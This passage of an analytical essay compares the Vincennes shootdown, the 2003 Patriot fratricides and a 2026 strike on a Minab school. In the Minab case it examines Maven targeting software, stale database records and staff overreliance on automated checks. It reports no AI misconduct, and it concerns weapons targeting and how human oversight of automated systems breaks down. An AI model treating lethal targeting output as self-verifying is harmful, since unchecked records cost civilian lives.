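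The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. Fogarty's report suggested that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. Some later analysts point out that the track's number had changed and its old number had been reassigned to another aircraft, so an officer who called up the old number could have read a correct altitude for the wrong plane. The displays did not help either. The large screens did not show altitude, and a smaller one showed it as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling.

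Anyone who read that number twice, a few seconds apart, could have noticed the mistake. One officer told the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the commander of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged it was no threat to his ship. But the captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire after learning of the possible threat, and he believed the transponder had already identified the aircraft as an F-14.

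The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of overreliance on a machine. The fused track was right, and the crew would have done better to rely on it more. (The Navy was investigating itself, and it found nobody negligent, but the recordings of altitude and transponder codes counted against its own crew.)

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system's software misidentified friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

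The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software used the aircraft's flight path and speed, and its criteria were broad because they had to cover many such missiles worldwide. The battery also queried the Tornado's transponder and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

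The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. Their training concentrated on recognising generic threats and did not prepare them to spot false alarms. A crew with a wider picture of the airspace might still have had doubts, but much of this battery's communications equipment was in transit from the United States, and the crew depended on a radio relay through another battery.

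In the F/A-18 case, the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. By then the Army had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby to prevent another accident. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready", apparently only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer still controlled the launchers but misjudged what the system would do next.

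In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It described the system's operation as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between Patriot units and friendly aircraft. In two million encounters, a system that made one fatal mistake per million would still shoot down two friendly aircraft. Even if Patriot's classifications were correct nearly all the time, a crew had much less reason to believe that a target classified as a missile was one than that accuracy would suggest. The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

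### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports 156 deaths: 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, while Bloomberg later reported more than 150, including at least 123 children.

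The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility.

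In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* says that the finding covered Minab and a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, and that the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". The mission's standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. The finding also does not establish what part software played, because an attack can be indiscriminate whether a person or a machine misidentified the target.

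### What Maven combines

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to prepare its strikes. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. These include satellite images, drone and radar data, and intelligence reports. Brian Hudson's commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

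Maven also contains a language model, Anthropic's Claude. Early reports quoted a Pentagon programmer who said a "Claude-based system" was involved in many operational decisions. Defense One (2026) objects that this misrepresents Claude's role at Central Command, where it is one part of the larger Maven system.

The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets. Pentagon officials, however, stress that it does not independently select or remove targets and that commanders decide what to strike. Both accounts could be accurate if Maven proposes a list and officers approve it, but the officers would then be choosing from targets the software had proposed.

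### How an outdated record reached targeting

The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017, walls divided the school from the military area and the two had separate entrances. Images from the following year show brightly painted buildings and a football field. Yet the main US targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

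The Free Press Journal, summarising Bloomberg's investigation, reports that at least one American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main database, where the record stayed the same. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs both the older database, MIDB, and its delayed replacement, MARS. According to The Decoder, the agency did not directly address the flaws or the delay when Bloomberg asked about them.

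The New York Times also reported that targeting officials had used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But images from 2019, seven years earlier, should have shown the walls and the football field, which were visible in 2018. Either the officials' images were older than reported, or they showed the school and nobody recognised it.

In Bayesian terms, the planners treated the record as a prior probability and never updated it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 in 100 such records are correct, so the odds that a listed site is still military are 99 to 1. If painted walls and a children's football field are 100 times as common at schools as at military sites, one clear picture showing them brings the odds to about even. Nobody would knowingly fire a Tomahawk at those odds. So even if the record was generally quite reliable, it was no substitute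 for a recent look.

Someone could also have found the mistake late in the process, during target vetting. This is an optional check in US doctrine on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether the review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

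### Time pressure and staff cuts

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time available to finalise targets. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed target list, including checking that each target fitted the operation's objectives. People familiar with the Pentagon's review said that staff using Maven did much of this work in minutes.

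The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians. These teams map civilian surroundings, look for signs of noncombatants, and suggest less risky ways to attack. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* cites reporting by The Intercept that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had shrunk from 40 people to nine in early 2025, and that Central Command's team was down to one person. Officials involved in the investigation said no one on these teams had reviewed the Minab site.

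In a hypothetical case where checking one site takes half an hour, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours. Fifty people could do that in ten hours each, while one person working 40 hours a week would need about three months.

A full team might not have saved the school, since its members could have checked other sites first or worked from the same old images. Some of the strongest criticism also comes from people who lost their positions, such as Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who was a senior adviser in the programme, as ProPublica reports. But these teams did look for civilians around proposed targets, and a school that had operated openly for years should have been relatively easy to find.

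### Who blames the data and who blames reliance on Maven?

In March, former officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were at fault for the strike on a school in Iran, because human analysts had been responsible for the target data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also includes a warning about the risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs". A preliminary US military inquiry traced the error to stale intelligence, according to Just Security. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's role in the strike unclear but said the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list.

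Bloomberg's September investigation drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They said this was one of several preventable failures that led to the strike.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. People familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government was responsible for data quality. They added that users can come to expect more from a system than the contract requires.

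These accounts may be compatible. Some people may have failed to update the record, and others may have left the error in place because they assumed that Maven would flag it. Palantir's statement covers what the company had agreed to do, but not what Central Command's staff believed or whether Maven's screens gave them any reason to believe it. A display that combined 150 sources without showing their dates could easily look as if somebody had checked them against each other. Published accounts do not establish whether Maven's display was like this.

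The claim about staff expectations also needs caution, because it comes from anonymous officials and "some personnel" could mean three people or thirty. Officials may prefer an explanation in which several small lapses combined, since it leaves nobody in particular to blame, and Palantir has contracts to protect.

If the officials are right, this was an unusual kind of overreliance, because the staff trusted the absence of a warning rather than a wrong warning or a misleading score. They took it to mean that the record was sound, although Maven was apparently not checking for that problem. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

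### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

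The new software checks for the kind of problem that some staff reportedly thought Maven was already checking for. This is a reasonable response, because a computer can compare the dates of thousands of records faster than any team can. A person familiar with the changes told Bloomberg that the new tools had already found some anomalies, but we don't know how many they missed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 site records are out of date and the software finds eight. That would help planners, but they might also stop checking the other 992 records, which include the two it missed.

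Open-source intelligence may be the more valuable addition because it is more independent. Software that rereads the same database can find contradictions within it, but may have no outside evidence to show that a consistent record is wrong. A school's website or a recent commercial image can provide that evidence. Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, though, so somebody has to change the record or the same mistake may recur in the next plan.

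A defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic. The Pentagon has not published figures that would allow anyone to compare Maven with the staff it cut.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's full inquiry, which began in March 2026, might resolve some of these disputes. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the main report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The same story cites officials who said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon said it was still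 under way.

That difference matters for a House bill that would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the report within 30 days of its completion. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon maintained that the inquiry was unfinished. ABC Color reported that, as of 27 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not disclosed its conclusions.

### Three different mistakes about what the system had checked

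| | Vincennes | Patriot | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the wrong identity entered | The crew's reading of the data | The software's classification | A site record, years before the strike |
| What contradicted it | Recorded altitude and a civilian code | The aircraft's later course and the wider air picture | Satellite images and an analyst's 2019 note |
| Who could have noticed | Anyone who compared two altitude readings | A crew or headquarters with a wider picture | Database analysts, target vetters or civilian-protection staff |
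| What people believed | The transponder had identified an F-14 | The software could tell a missile from an aircraft | Maven would flag stale intelligence, according to officials' accounts of some staff |

The three failures needed different remedies. Flight 655 might have been saved if the crew had trusted its display more, while Patriot crews needed to trust theirs less. At Minab, planners could have read the screen correctly and still misidentified the target, so they needed either newer evidence or a clear warning that nobody had recently verified the record.

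Time was short in all three cases, for different reasons. The Vincennes and Patriot crews believed they were under attack and might die if they waited. The school at Minab was a fixed building, and most of the pressure there came from the order to strike so many targets at once. Leaving a doubtful site off the first day's list would have been far less dangerous than holding fire against a real missile.

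### No count of correct uses

People investigate these cases because they ended in disaster. Nobody has published a comparable count of how often Aegis, Patriot or Maven helped someone avoid a misidentification. Without counts of both failures and successes, researchers cannot calculate how well operators tell right output from wrong, as they can in an experiment. The Defense Science Board's estimate of Patriot encounters comes closest, but it covers only opportunities for a mistake, not how often crews caught one.

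The accuracy figure that journalists quote for Maven does not fill the gap. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives roughly 60 per cent, which appears to come from Katrina Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg article, *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. Manson reported that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, and that Maven's figure could fall below 30 per cent in snow.

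The figure was therefore two years old at the time of the strike and measured how well software recognised an object in a picture. It would be a misuse of the figure to infer from it that 5,400 of the 13,500 strikes in Iran had wrong targets. Even if Maven had recognised every tank, it could still have passed on the wrong record for the school.

None of the cases isolates the effect of AI either. Aegis and Patriot ran on conventional software, without today's learned models. Outdated data has also led forces to strike the wrong building without such models. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Then CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the databases used to check the target listed the embassy at its old address. A mistake like the one at Minab might therefore have happened without Maven, although a slower process would have given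 people more time to find it.

The same difficulty affects *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) analysis of early US use of military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars. Civilian harm increased when the technology was introduced, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it, which counts against claims that AI had already made strikes there safer. But Project Maven, the programme from which today's system grew, began in April 2017, a month after President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, so the looser rules may explain more of the increase than the software does.

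Central Command could get closer to an answer by taking a random sample of past targets from its own records. Analysts who had not seen the original files would establish what each site was. Central Command could then count how many wrong identities Maven had flagged, how many the planners had caught without it, and how many both had missed.
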